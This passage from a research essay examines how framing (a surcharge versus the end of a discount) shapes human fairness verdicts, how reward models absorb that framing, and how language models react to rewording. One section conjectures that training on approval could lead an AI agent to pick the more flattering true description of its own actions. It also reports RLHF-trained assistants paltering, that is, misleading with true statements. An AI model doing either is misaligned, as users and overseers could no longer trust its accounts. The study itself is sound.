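Because the rule depends only on an item's features, judging violations directly and identifying the features should give the same result. But people found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. Each setting had 2,000 items, with 20 people per item in each condition. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and online comments, and between 15 and 20 points for school meals and pets. Telling the workers who identified features what the judgment was for did not remove the gap.

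This resembles a framing effect more than the contrast between ratings and comparisons does, because the same facts should settle both questions. It isn't purely a framing effect, though, because someone who has to accuse a pet owner of breaking a rule may reasonably want to be more certain that the dog is large. Similarly, annotators who check a list of facts, such as whether the dealer's price rose and whether costs rose, could produce more "unfair" labels than annotators who decide directly whether the dealer acted unfairly.

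In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 Prolific workers to five versions of a form for labelling tweets as hate speech or offensive language. The versions used the same definitions and 3,000 tweets, and differed only in the layout and order of the task. Workers who saw both options on one screen labelled 26.8 percent of the tweets as hate speech, while those who went through all their tweets for hate speech and then again for offensive language labelled 33.5 percent. The share labelled as offensive language ranged from 51.6 to 59.0 percent across the five versions.

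These differences of about 7 points are much smaller than the 29 to 41 points in the fairness surveys, but changing the layout is also a much weaker intervention than redescribing what a firm did. Fairness judgments are clearly opinions, and survey research cited by Kern and colleagues found that questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts.

### From survey respondents to annotators

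The closest study of annotators and wages is *The Minimum Wage as an Anchor* (Soatto, 2022). Soatto described a common job to Prolific workers in the United States and asked what wage would be fair. Some also read a figure for the minimum wage. When that figure was between $5 and $15 an hour, the average answer moved toward it. When it was an unrealistic $50 or $100, most people answered close to it, while the others stayed much nearer to the answers of people who saw no minimum.

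This is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move toward a number they have already seen. It is not a framing effect, because a question that states a minimum wage contains information that the other question lacks. A worker might reasonably think that a place with a $15 minimum is more expensive to live in. Still, the result is relevant to the 1986 pairs. The explanation for those pairs depends on the description supplying a price or wage that people treat as normal, and Soatto's survey suggests that a number in the question can influence what online workers consider fair pay.

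Applying the fairness surveys to AI annotators therefore remains an inference, but it would be surprising if annotators were immune to framing. They are members of the same public, and many framing effects involving money also occur among the online workers whom researchers often hire for annotation. Li and Feldman, for example, recruited their participants on Mechanical Turk. Expertise doesn't reliably protect people either, since framing affected experienced physicians and local politicians in their own fields.

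The size of the effect is much harder to predict, because annotation differs from a telephone survey. Professional annotators may receive guidelines for judging a case. They may also see many similar questions in a row and notice inconsistencies in their own answers, which Kahneman and colleagues' respondents had no opportunity to do. And they usually judge a model's answer rather than the dealer, so a clear, careful answer may win even if the annotator disagrees with its verdict.

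The last difference could weaken the effect considerably. Suppose annotators compare an answer that calls the dealer unfair with one that calls the increase acceptable. If everyone chooses the answer that matches their own verdict, and the verdicts are as they were in 1986, 71 percent will choose "unfair" when the user mentions a surcharge and 42 percent when the user mentions a discount. Now suppose that half of the choices depend only on style and split evenly. The shares become

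0.5 × 71 + 0.5 × 50 = 60.5 percent for the surcharge, and

0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × 50 = 46 percent for the discount.

If style decides half of the choices, the gap falls from 29 points to 14.5, but the majority still changes sides. The figure of one half is invented, and the true share probably varies a lot between tasks.

Annotators will therefore probably judge a surcharge more harshly than the end of a discount, and a wage cut more harshly than a raise below inflation. The inference is fairly strong for the direction of the effect but weak for its size. The 1986 percentages are a reasonable starting point for an untrained annotator who gives a direct verdict on a single scenario, but they may be far too high for a trained annotator who compares two long answers.

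## What does a reward model learn from verdicts that depend on wording?

A reward model learns from a record of each judgment, which normally contains the prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice. If annotators judge a surcharge more harshly than the end of a discount, the model can learn a separate verdict for each wording as long as the record includes the wording they reacted to. Otherwise, it can only learn a mixture of the two verdicts.

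### When the wording is in the prompt

As an illustration, suppose annotators choose between an answer that says "acceptable" and one that says "unfair", and style plays no part, so that their choices match the car verdicts Kahneman and colleagues collected. The Bradley–Terry model then fits these gaps in score:

surcharge wording: r(acceptable) − r(unfair) = ln(0.29/0.71) ≈ −0.90

discount wording: r(acceptable) − r(unfair) = ln(0.58/0.42) ≈ +0.32.

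Policy training can then widen the difference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how training combines conflicting judgments, describes this general risk. The table shows how often the trained system would say "acceptable" if the starting model were equally likely to give either answer.

| Penalty strength β | Surcharge wording | Discount wording | Difference in points |
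|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 58% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 14.3% | 65.6% | 51.3 |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 96.2% | 96.2 |

When the penalty is weak, a customer who writes that the dealer charged $200 above list price will almost always get the answer that this was unfair, while a dealer who writes about ending a $200 discount will almost always get the answer that it was acceptable.

Ordinary testing would not flag this as a fault. Developers usually check a reward model by counting how often it ranks two answers the way annotators did. If half of the test questions use each wording, a model that always scores "unfair" higher will match 71 percent of the choices about the surcharge and 42 percent of those about the discount, or 56.5 percent overall. A model that reproduces the framing effect by switching sides with the wording will do better, matching 71 and 58 percent, or 64.5 percent overall.

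Reward models can pick up cues from prompts. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The models were not given the standard used for each pair. But most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and the models learned to score answers to those prompts by harmlessness and answers to ordinary requests by helpfulness. To hide which standard applied, the researchers had to relabel a random half of the data using the opposite standard. However, an attempt to provoke bad behaviour differs from an ordinary request much more obviously than a surcharge differs from the end of a discount.

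*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports something closer to a framing effect. Ten open reward models scored every token (a word or part of a word) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" and then to the same question about the worst thing. On the first question, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. On the second, the average pattern reversed, though only five models showed the reversal individually. The paper compares this to people who focus on attractions when choosing a holiday and on drawbacks when cancelling one. The comparison is loose, because naming the best thing and naming the worst thing are different tasks, and a good reward model should score answers to them differently.

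Some sensitivity to wording doesn't come from annotators. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to paraphrase the prompts and answers in a standard test of reward models. The accuracy of a conventionally trained reward model fell by 5 to 12 points, depending on the type of question. Automatic paraphrases sometimes change the meaning, which could explain part of the drop. Even so, a developer who finds that a reward model treats a surcharge and the end of a discount differently can't assume that it learned this from people. The direction of the difference would be a clue, because a framing effect copied from annotators should make the model harsher on the surcharge, while general brittleness could push it either way.

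The calculation for the car also gives every prompt its own scores, whereas a real reward model computes all its scores from one set of parameters. Training on questions about surcharges could therefore make it harsher on surcharges that weren't in its training data, including some that most people would accept. Halpern and colleagues describe a more extreme result, which Ge and colleagues proved for reward models that score an answer as a weighted sum of fixed features and learn only the weights. Such a model can rank two answers in the opposite order from every annotator, because the same weights must also fit the other comparisons.

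### When the wording is missing from the record

A company might show annotators a case in ordinary prose but store it as a row of figures with the old and new prices. It might also describe the case in instructions that the reward model never receives. Some frames don't appear in any text. An annotator who is used to buying cars at a discount may treat the discounted price as normal regardless of the prompt's wording.

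Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the model that learns from it, such as the annotator's identity or the standard the annotator applied. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 paper on learned voting rules, describes hidden context as covering "annotator type, rubric, or situational factors". A description shown to annotators but not to the model fits both accounts.

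Let q be the share of questions about the car that used the surcharge wording. If the record leaves the wording out, the share of annotators who choose "acceptable" is

0.29q + 0.58(1 − q) = 0.58 − 0.29q.

This falls below one half when q exceeds 0.08/0.29, or about 28 percent. The table shows what the reward model would learn at different values of q and how often a policy trained with β = 0.1 would say "acceptable".

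| Questions with surcharge wording | Annotators choosing "acceptable" | Score gap | Policy says "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.0% | +0.32 | 96% |
| 20% | 52.2% | +0.09 | 71% |
| 40% | 46.4% | −0.14 | 19% |
| 100% | 29.0% | −0.90 | under 0.1% |

If the company had used the surcharge wording for 40 percent of its questions instead of 20 percent, the system would usually give the opposite verdict, even though no annotator had changed their mind. The crossover at 28 percent is a rough estimate because, with 123 respondents, the true share who accept the end of the discount could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 67 percent. At 49 percent, "unfair" would be the majority verdict for any mix of wordings, and at 67 percent the crossover would be at about 45 percent.

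This can happen without anyone intending it, because q may reflect the habits of whoever wrote the questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooled comparisons yield a score that depends on the sampling scheme, the assumed model of labels and the loss function, rather than a neutral human preference, and that the same is true of DPO. Here q is part of the sampling scheme. With more complicated judgments, the reward model may even learn a rule that no group of annotators holds. *AllotNet* (2026) describes this danger for a single reward fitted to many cultures' judgments about humanitarian aid.

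A model trained on such records would give the same verdict whenever it saw the same prices, so it might look more consistent than the annotators, but only because the records left out why the annotators disagreed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues observed a mixture of this kind in a real reward model. After relabelling half of the data, they tested their models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4 percent of these prompts, compared with 3.7 percent for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1 percent for the model trained on both. The hidden context was a difference in instructions, which is a stronger influence than a change of wording, and GPT-3.5 supplied the new labels. But the problem was the same, because the reward model's input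 did not show why similar pairs of answers had opposite labels.

### Which mixture does the model learn?

With only two answers, the learned ranking follows the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what happens with any number of answers. Let u(a, z) be the value of answer a in hidden context z, which could be the frame. In each context, the annotator chooses the answer with the higher value and splits ties evenly. The model never receives z, so all it can learn from is

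p(a, b) = the probability, across contexts, that the annotator chooses a over b.

The Borda count of an answer is its average chance of winning. With n possible answers, and counting each answer as tied with itself,

BC(a) = (1/n) × the sum of p(a, b) over all answers b.

The theorem says that the reward model gives a a higher score than b exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b). The proof rests on what it means for the scores to fit the data as well as possible. At the best fit, adjusting a single score can't improve matters, which for answer a requires

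the sum of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) over all b = the sum of p(a, b) over all b.

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for answer a, and the right side is the number that answer actually gets. The predicted number rises with r(a), so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation back to Ernst Zermelo. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

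We can judge this mixture by comparing its ranking of answers with the ranking by expected utility, the average of u(a, z) across contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings agree if an answer's value in a given context equals its average value plus random noise that is independent across answers and has the same distribution for each. The difference between two answers' noise must also be able to fall arbitrarily close to zero, as it can with ordinary bell-curve noise.

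A frame affects the answers together. The surcharge wording, for example, makes "unfair" look better and "acceptable" look worse at the same time. The theorem therefore no longer guarantees that the two rankings agree, though they may still do so in a particular case.

They can disagree even when most annotators side with expected utility on every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct this example:

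| Answer | Value across contexts | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 60%, 0 in 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 in 90%, 1 in 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 in all | 2 | 0.33 |

Answer A beats answer B in 60 percent of contexts and has more than twice B's expected utility. But B gets the higher score because it beats answer C 90 percent of the time, while A beats C only 60 percent of the time. Without C in the data, A would rank first. The verdict a system learns can therefore depend on which other answers annotators saw.

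Near-copies of an answer matter for the same reason. Language models tend to produce many paraphrases of a few basic answers, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that standard reward learning is not robust to adding such paraphrases. In the example, adding a second version of C would increase B's lead over A from 0.03 to 0.10.

### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which answer someone preferred but not how strongly. Suppose a store runs short of heaters and can either raise the price or ration them. Rationing always scores 0. In 60 percent of cases, the buyers can easily wait and raising the price scores 1. In the other 40 percent, some families go cold and it scores −4. These numbers are invented, but if annotators choose the better option each time, raising the price wins 60 percent of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. Its expected utility is

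0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−4) = −1,

which is worse than rationing.

If the −4 were −1, the expected utility of raising the price would be +0.2, making it the better policy, but the annotators' choices would stay the same. No method that uses only these choices can tell the two situations apart, however many it collects. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that any deterministic method of learning scores from comparisons, even unlimited ones, will in some case rank options differently from expected utility.

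The Borda count fails here because it uses only the rank of each option's value, not its size, so a disastrous option and a slightly disappointing one both count as losing. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives a related example in which the option with the highest total utility is never the best choice for any single question, so the Borda count doesn't select it. Ignoring intensity isn't always a flaw, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a rule that followed the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

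Expected utility looks like the right target in the heater example because the hidden context is a fact about the buyers that ought to matter, but it is less convincing when the hidden context is a frame. Suppose an annotator values the dealer's price increase at −2 under the surcharge wording and +1 under the discount wording. If half of the questions use each wording, the average is −0.5. If only a fifth mention a surcharge, it is +0.4. The average depends on q just as the majority verdict does, even though the dealer has done the same thing in both cases. Recording how strongly annotators feel would fix the heater problem, but we still wouldn't know which value to give the price increase. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of values for each answer and could at least show a conflict that is lost in a single number.

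### Wrong labels and stable accuracy

A developer might hope to notice unreliable labels from a drop in test accuracy. Wu, who ran the swapped-answer experiment, also tested how reward models respond to wrong labels. Wu took 160,800 training comparisons from the same Anthropic dataset, reversed the labels on a random 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of them, and trained two types of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion. Wu then tested the models on 8,552 comparisons with the original labels.

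Wu measured the strength of the signal as the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The gap halved with about 16 percent wrong labels for the smaller model and about 33 percent for the larger one. Accuracy fell by only 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points when 10, 20 and 30 percent of labels were reversed. But even with 10 percent reversed, the smaller model ranked about 11 percent of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels.

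The Bradley–Terry formula explains much of this. If 75 percent of annotators prefer A to B and a random 20 percent of labels are wrong, the recorded share becomes

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

The best-fitting gap falls from 1.10 to 0.62, but A still has the higher score, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, random errors move every share toward one half but not past it.

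When Wu reversed the 30 percent of labels where the scores were closest, the signal almost disappeared, while reversing the 30 percent with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Wu also had reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and checked the choices with a model trained on the original labels. With half of the training labels reversed, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, but the faulty model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, which could mislead a developer who relied on them.

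The label errors in Wu's experiment were random or aimed at particular pairs, and none came from a change of wording. A framing effect is probably harder to detect. Changing the wording from a discount to a surcharge lowers the share who choose "acceptable" from 58 to 29 percent, which reverses the majority verdict, whereas random errors would only move 58 percent closer to 50. Wu also tested the models on labels the experiment had not altered, but a company's test labels usually come from the same annotators and questions as its training labels. Both sets would then contain the same framing effect, and accuracy might not fall at all. Close moral questions may be especially vulnerable if framing has the most influence where people have no firm view, but Wu's experiment did not test this.

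The results may not apply to the largest systems. Wu notes that production reward models are often much bigger and might tolerate more errors, since the larger of the two models did. The original labels also contained many errors, so the true share of wrong labels was higher than the share Wu reversed.

### An incentive to choose the favourable description

In the examples so far, a user or a developer supplied the description. An AI system that acts for someone also has to describe its own actions, so training can influence the description as well as the act. What follows is largely conjecture, though it assumes only the standard training method.

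Suppose a system manages prices for the dealer and raises the price of the car by $200. It then reports either that it "set the price $200 above list" or that it "ended the $200 discount". Both are true because the manufacturer lowered the list price by $200 on the same day. Bradley–Terry scores aren't comparable across prompts, but these reports answer the same prompt, so the system can get a higher reward by switching from one to the other.

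If the reports differ in score by as much as the two car verdicts do, the gap is 0.32 − (−0.90), or about 1.22. A policy that started at even odds would, after training with β = 1, choose the discount report about 3.4 times as often as the other, or about 11 times as often with β = 0.5. The buyer pays the same either way. Training makes higher-scoring text more likely, so this can happen without any intention to deceive.

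Annotators who saw both reports side by side might realise that they described the same price and refuse to favour either. But the Borda theorem suggests that this may not be enough. Suppose annotators split evenly between the two reports, but prefer the discount report to some third answer 58 percent of the time and the surcharge report to that same answer only 29 percent of the time. The Borda counts are then

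discount report: (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.58) / 3 ≈ 0.53

surcharge report: (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.29) / 3 = 0.43.

The discount report still gets the higher score, because most of its advantage comes from comparisons in which nobody saw the other description.

The nearest evidence comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested small Llama models as shopping assistants before and after RLHF training aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The paper measured paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After training, paltering rose by 57.8 percent, while the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48 percent. The estimated harm from paltering to the quality of shoppers' purchases also nearly doubled.

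The models' internal probabilities, which the researchers used as a measure of belief, changed much less than their claims did. This suggests that the models still encoded the facts, and it fits the idea that training for approval can change how a system describes things without changing what it could accurately report.

The evidence supports only part of the conjecture. The assistants described products, not their own conduct, and they also made many more false claims, so they were not simply choosing among accurate descriptions. On a broader test of 100 assistant roles, paltering rose by only 7.9 percent. A language model did the labelling, and human judges often disagreed about what counted as misleading. Liang and colleagues did not test whether a system learns to prefer "ended a discount" to "added a surcharge".

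A system that planned ahead could go further and change what people regard as normal. It might set a high list price and offer a permanent discount, then present any later increase as a reduction in the discount. It might also pay workers partly in bonuses that are easier to withdraw than wages. Businesses can already do both. It is an open question whether training on human approval would lead an AI system to do the same.

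## Do trained language models judge fairness differently under different wordings?

No published study appears to have tested a language model on the car, inflation or bonus pair. Tests on related questions suggest that many models change their moral and economic judgments when the wording changes. It is less clear how much this resembles the human framing effect, because models also change their answers after trivial edits, and many of the paired wordings differ in substance as well as form.

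### The snow shovel simulations

The closest test uses the snow shovel question from the Canadian surveys. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) put the question to text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Each prompt gave the model a political outlook, from socialist to libertarian, and a new price of $16, $20, $40 or $100. The store "raises" the price in some prompts and "changes" it in others.

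The verb changed the answer in only one case. At $20, the socialist persona called the price change "unfair" with the neutral verb and "very unfair" with "raises". The published Canadian percentages combine "unfair" and "very unfair", so by that measure there was no framing effect.

Dual entitlement would predict this result, because both versions give $15 as the old price and so supply the same reference transaction. In the car pair, by contrast, the wording can change which price respondents treat as normal. We therefore can't tell from the verb's lack of effect on GPT-3 whether the model would judge a surcharge more harshly than the end of a discount.

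Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) revised the paper under the same title and ran the shovel question on GPT-4, but did not compare the verbs. They collected 100 answers for each combination of four prices and six political outlooks, or 2,400 in all. Political outlook affected the ratings far more than price did. On a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair), libertarian personas rated the store about 2.3 points higher than socialist ones, while raising the price from $16 to $100 lowered the rating by only about half a point. The overall share of "unfair" answers therefore depends on how many personas of each kind the researcher includes, so it is hard to compare with the 82 percent in Canada.

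Horton and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 had memorised the shovel study. They translated the question into ten languages, had GPT-4 write ten similar scenarios (such as a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday), and had it write ten more that were meant to produce different answers. Left-wing personas were harsher than libertarian ones in every version, although the differences between the personas in the middle were less clear in the translations. The pattern is therefore probably not specific to the shovel question. But GPT-4 may still be relying on descriptions of socialist and libertarian views in its training data, which could produce the same pattern in new scenarios.

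Memorisation would be a more serious problem for the three framing pairs. A model that recognises the car question could reproduce the published human pattern or give the consistent answer that a textbook recommends. New scenarios with the same structure would be a better test.

### Reference points in other money questions

Some experiments change the reference point more directly. Horton and colleagues asked five models to divide a safety budget between cars and highways, and varied which division was already in place, so a 60–40 split could keep the current budget in one version and move money in another. Making an option the status quo multiplied its odds of being chosen over an otherwise identical alternative by about 2.5 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.1 for DeepSeek, 2.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.4 for GPT-4o. In Horton's earlier version with GPT-3, no simulated respondent chose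 the 60–40 split under a neutral description, but it became the most common choice when it was the status quo.

This resembles the car pair more than the shovel question does, because the final outcome stays the same while the starting point changes. But the models weren't judging fairness, and an existing budget can be a good reason to avoid disruption. The result supports only one step of the dual entitlement explanation, that models respond to which terms are already in place.

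The minimum wage survey also included GPT-3. Soatto found the same anchoring in the model as in people, though the model's answers averaged $5.32 an hour lower. But when the minimum was $50 or $100, most of GPT-3's answers, unlike most people's, stayed close to its answers with no minimum. Small changes in punctuation and spelling also shifted the model's answers. In one test, changing "he" to "she" lowered GPT-3's answer for the fair wage from $15 to $12, but in a later test both pronouns gave $12.

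Models don't reproduce every human framing effect involving money. Tversky and Kahneman found that 68 percent of people would go to another store to save a fixed amount on a cheap item, but only 29 percent would go to save the same amount on an expensive one. A replication with 7,228 people found a smaller gap, 49 versus 32 percent. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports that a GPT model chose to make the trip in all 1,040 runs, whichever item was cheaper at the other store. The model could have compared only the savings, or it could have been so inclined to accept any discount that a framing effect couldn't show up.

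### Rewording that is meant to preserve the facts

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested wording on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, contains 24,070 choices between two options, drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They first recorded which option a model chose, then changed the description in one of three ways:

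- Value-laden narration retells the scenario in terms of values that favour the other option.
- A change of time horizon stresses the short-term consequences of the other option and the long-term consequences of the model's original choice.
- Vivid narration describes the other option in more concrete language.

The prompts that generated the new versions required the facts to stay the same, and a language model then filtered the results for factual accuracy, among other things. Its scores agreed fairly well with human judgments. Each choice appeared again with its labels swapped, in case a model preferred whichever option came first.

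The new descriptions changed 28.6 percent of decisions on average, but paraphrases with no intended framing also changed many. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed, with the rate for paraphrases in brackets.

| Change in description | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden narration | 39.9 (18.0) | 36.3 (21.4) | 47.2 (21.5) |
| Time horizon | 30.2 (23.3) | 23.0 (15.9) | 37.9 (19.8) |
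| Vivid narration | 17.4 (18.5) | 8.6 (11.3) | 14.0 (14.0) |

The nine paraphrase rates average about 18 percent, so general instability could account for well over half of the headline figure. Vivid narration had no more effect than paraphrasing. Value-laden narration clearly had a larger effect, and it also moved the models' probabilities further. For Llama, it changed 30.5 percent of decisions while shifting the probability of each option by at least 15 percentage points, compared with only 3.9 percent for paraphrases.

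Even this comparison is biased towards finding a larger framing effect, because the new descriptions were always slanted against the model's original choice, while the paraphrases weren't slanted in any particular direction. The result is a good measure of how easily a slanted description can overturn a decision, but it probably overstates how often two users who describe the same case in their own words would get different verdicts.

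The value-laden descriptions are also not equivalent. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". Whether a platform should remove the post depends largely on whether it is harmful, so a careful moderator could reasonably decide differently after reading the last version. Changing the time horizon changed 78.8 percent of Llama's triage decisions, compared with 42.2 percent for paraphrases, but a doctor should care whether a treatment helps now or months from now. The car pair is much closer to equivalent.

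The three models in the table are small and date from 2024. Hwang and colleagues report similar patterns in closed, smaller and larger models, and propose a method to reduce the effect.

Even smaller edits than paraphrasing can change a model's moral judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that judgments changed when two options were relabelled from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Anyone who tests the car pair on a model therefore needs to know how much its judgment varies under edits that don't change the substance.

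### Omissions and the word "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models, which an earlier preprint lists as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, either gave advice or answered as if they were participants. They showed a stronger tendency than people to judge harmful actions as worse than equally harmful failures to act (omission bias).

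This could matter for the fairness pairs, because the milder version of each looks more like an omission. The dealer stops giving a discount, the owners stop paying a bonus, and the company fails to raise pay in line with inflation. A model with amplified omission bias might therefore show a larger gap than the Canadian respondents did, but this is conjecture because none of the dilemmas tested it. *OMIT the Action* (2026) also criticises the earlier evidence for relying on only 13 paired scenarios and few model families.

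*OMIT the Action* treats omission bias as a moral version of the framing effect. This is reasonable only if acting and failing to act are morally equivalent in the case being judged, which many people would deny.

The second bias, a tendency to answer "no" to moral questions, is harder to defend because it persisted even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. Cheung and colleagues found it in every model in their second study except GPT-4o, but not in people. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models also showed both biases in everyday dilemmas, and that human participants again did not.

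A model's tendency to answer "no" could easily be mistaken for a framing effect. Suppose a model is evenly divided about the dealer, but this tendency makes it answer "no" 73 percent of the time. It will appear to judge the price increase unfair 27 percent of the time when asked whether it was unfair, and 73 percent of the time when asked whether it was fair. This 46-point gap is larger than the gap in any of the Canadian pairs, even though neither question mentions a discount or surcharge. To isolate the effect of the description, a researcher has to keep the question the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the bias into effects of stance, position, word and verdict.

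Reward models don't simply reverse their scores when a question is reversed. Christian and colleagues asked for the best thing ever and the worst thing ever, and found that many answers scored badly on both questions and a few, including "depends", scored well on both. This is partly sensible, because a fragment of computer code is a bad answer to either question. But it means that a developer can't work out how a reward model would score answers to "Was this fair?" from its scores for "Was this unfair?"

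### A test on a more recent model

No published test of price or wage fairness appears to have used a model released in 2026. The closest recent evidence is about dividing goods. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Terra and several older models the same questions that 150 people had answered. In each question, the respondent is one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. Some respondents said whether their share was acceptable. Others said whether they wanted to swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted a refusal to swap as a judgment that the share was fair.

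People judged their share fair 73 percent of the time when asked if it was acceptable, but 31 percent of the time when offered a swap. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the figures were 30 and 26 percent, not a significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro also changed little, from 28 to 26 percent. Phi-4, a smaller model, resembled people more closely, at 63 and 26 percent. DeepSeek-R1 judged its share fair more often when offered a swap, with the figure rising from 25 to 46 percent.

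This comparison doesn't test framing alone, because a person can find a share acceptable and still prefer someone else's. Han and colleagues describe the two questions as different decision problems. They also tried a smaller change, replacing "acceptable" with "fair", as Gao had suggested for the fairness surveys. This lowered the proportion of favourable verdicts across the models, though the models with more advanced reasoning were less affected.

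GPT-5.6-Terra seems to have judged consistently because it applied a strict rule. It accepted every division in which it would not have preferred another pirate's share. It accepted fewer than 1 percent of those that met only a weaker standard, the maximin share, while people accepted 46 percent. The maximin share is the most a person could guarantee themselves by dividing the goods and then receiving the worst part. A model can therefore be more consistent than people while agreeing with them less. A strict rule about final prices could also produce consistent verdicts on the car, if the question stated those prices.

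### Which stage of training is responsible?

A model could pick up sensitivity to wording from the text it learns to predict, from example answers in later training, or from human judgments of its own answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the first two sources in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, using a method they call cross-tuning. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two sets of instructions with example answers. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, including the framing effect.

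Models had more similar biases when they shared the same pretraining than when they were trained on the same instructions, which is evidence against the instruction data having caused the biases. On a measure of how well the groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping models by pretraining scored 0.10, grouping by instructions 0.03 and random grouping 0.01. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained showed the same pattern.

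The groups still overlapped heavily, and the two main models differ in architecture as well as pretraining data. Pretraining also seems to have more effect on which biases a model develops than on whether they are visible before further training. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, neither model showed much bias before instruction tuning. With tuning, T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. Most versions kept their original direction when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instructions.

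Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the omission and yes–no biases probably arise when developers adapt models for use as chatbots. This is consistent with the cross-tuning result if pretraining creates a tendency that later training brings out. But neither study isolates the effect of human feedback. Itzhak and colleagues tested training on example answers, and adapting a chatbot usually combines that with preference-based training.

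Reward models may get some of their preferences from pretraining rather than from human judgments. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same pretrained model ranked words slightly more alike, even after accounting for their position on a standard leaderboard. Many also gave higher scores to common words, regardless of how positive the words were. Annotators have no obvious reason to prefer common words, so this tendency may come from pretraining.

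Training a model directly on human fairness verdicts doesn't necessarily teach it how people judge fairness. Han and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4 and Gemma 3 on the human answers about treasure. Phi-4 improved on the acceptability questions mainly by giving the most common human answer instead of distinguishing fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40 percent. Han and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on a small dataset, so preference-based training on more data could produce different results.

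The obvious way to measure the contribution of human feedback is to give the same model the car pair immediately before and after preference-based training. Even then, a change in the percentages could be misleading. Suppose that before this training, the model calls the surcharge unfair 95 percent of the time and the end of the discount unfair 85 percent of the time. Suppose also that the reward model ignores the wording and always scores "acceptable" 2.5 points above "unfair". With a penalty strength of 1, the standard training objective divides the odds of "unfair" by exp(2.5), or about 12, in both cases:

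surcharge: odds of 19 become 1.56, or 61 percent unfair

discount: odds of 5.67 become 0.47, or 32 percent unfair.

The gap between the two wordings grows from 10 to 29 points after training, although the feedback contained no framing effect. The odds ratio is about 3.4 both before and after training, so researchers who compared odds would not blame the annotators for a sensitivity the model already had.

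## Does pooling many annotators remove the effect?

Developers usually collect verdicts from several annotators and either take the majority or fit a reward model to all of them. This cancels out mistakes that annotators make independently, but not a shift in judgment shared by everyone who saw the same wording.

### Independent errors and shared shifts

Suppose n annotators judge the dealer's price increase under one wording. The share who call it acceptable is

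observed share = average across the wordings + shift due to this wording + chance error.

The chance error is the variation between one sample of annotators and another. Its typical size, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share under that wording and n is the number of annotators. With 1,000 annotators, this is about 1.5 percentage points for either version of the car question, and with 100,000 it is about 0.15. The shift caused by wording does not depend on n. In the Canadian surveys, 29 percent accepted the surcharge and 58 percent accepted the end of the discount, so each wording moved the share 14.5 points from the average of 43.5 percent.

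Larger panels make contradictory labels more likely. The figures in the table apply if a separate panel judges each version of the car question and the 1986 percentages still hold.

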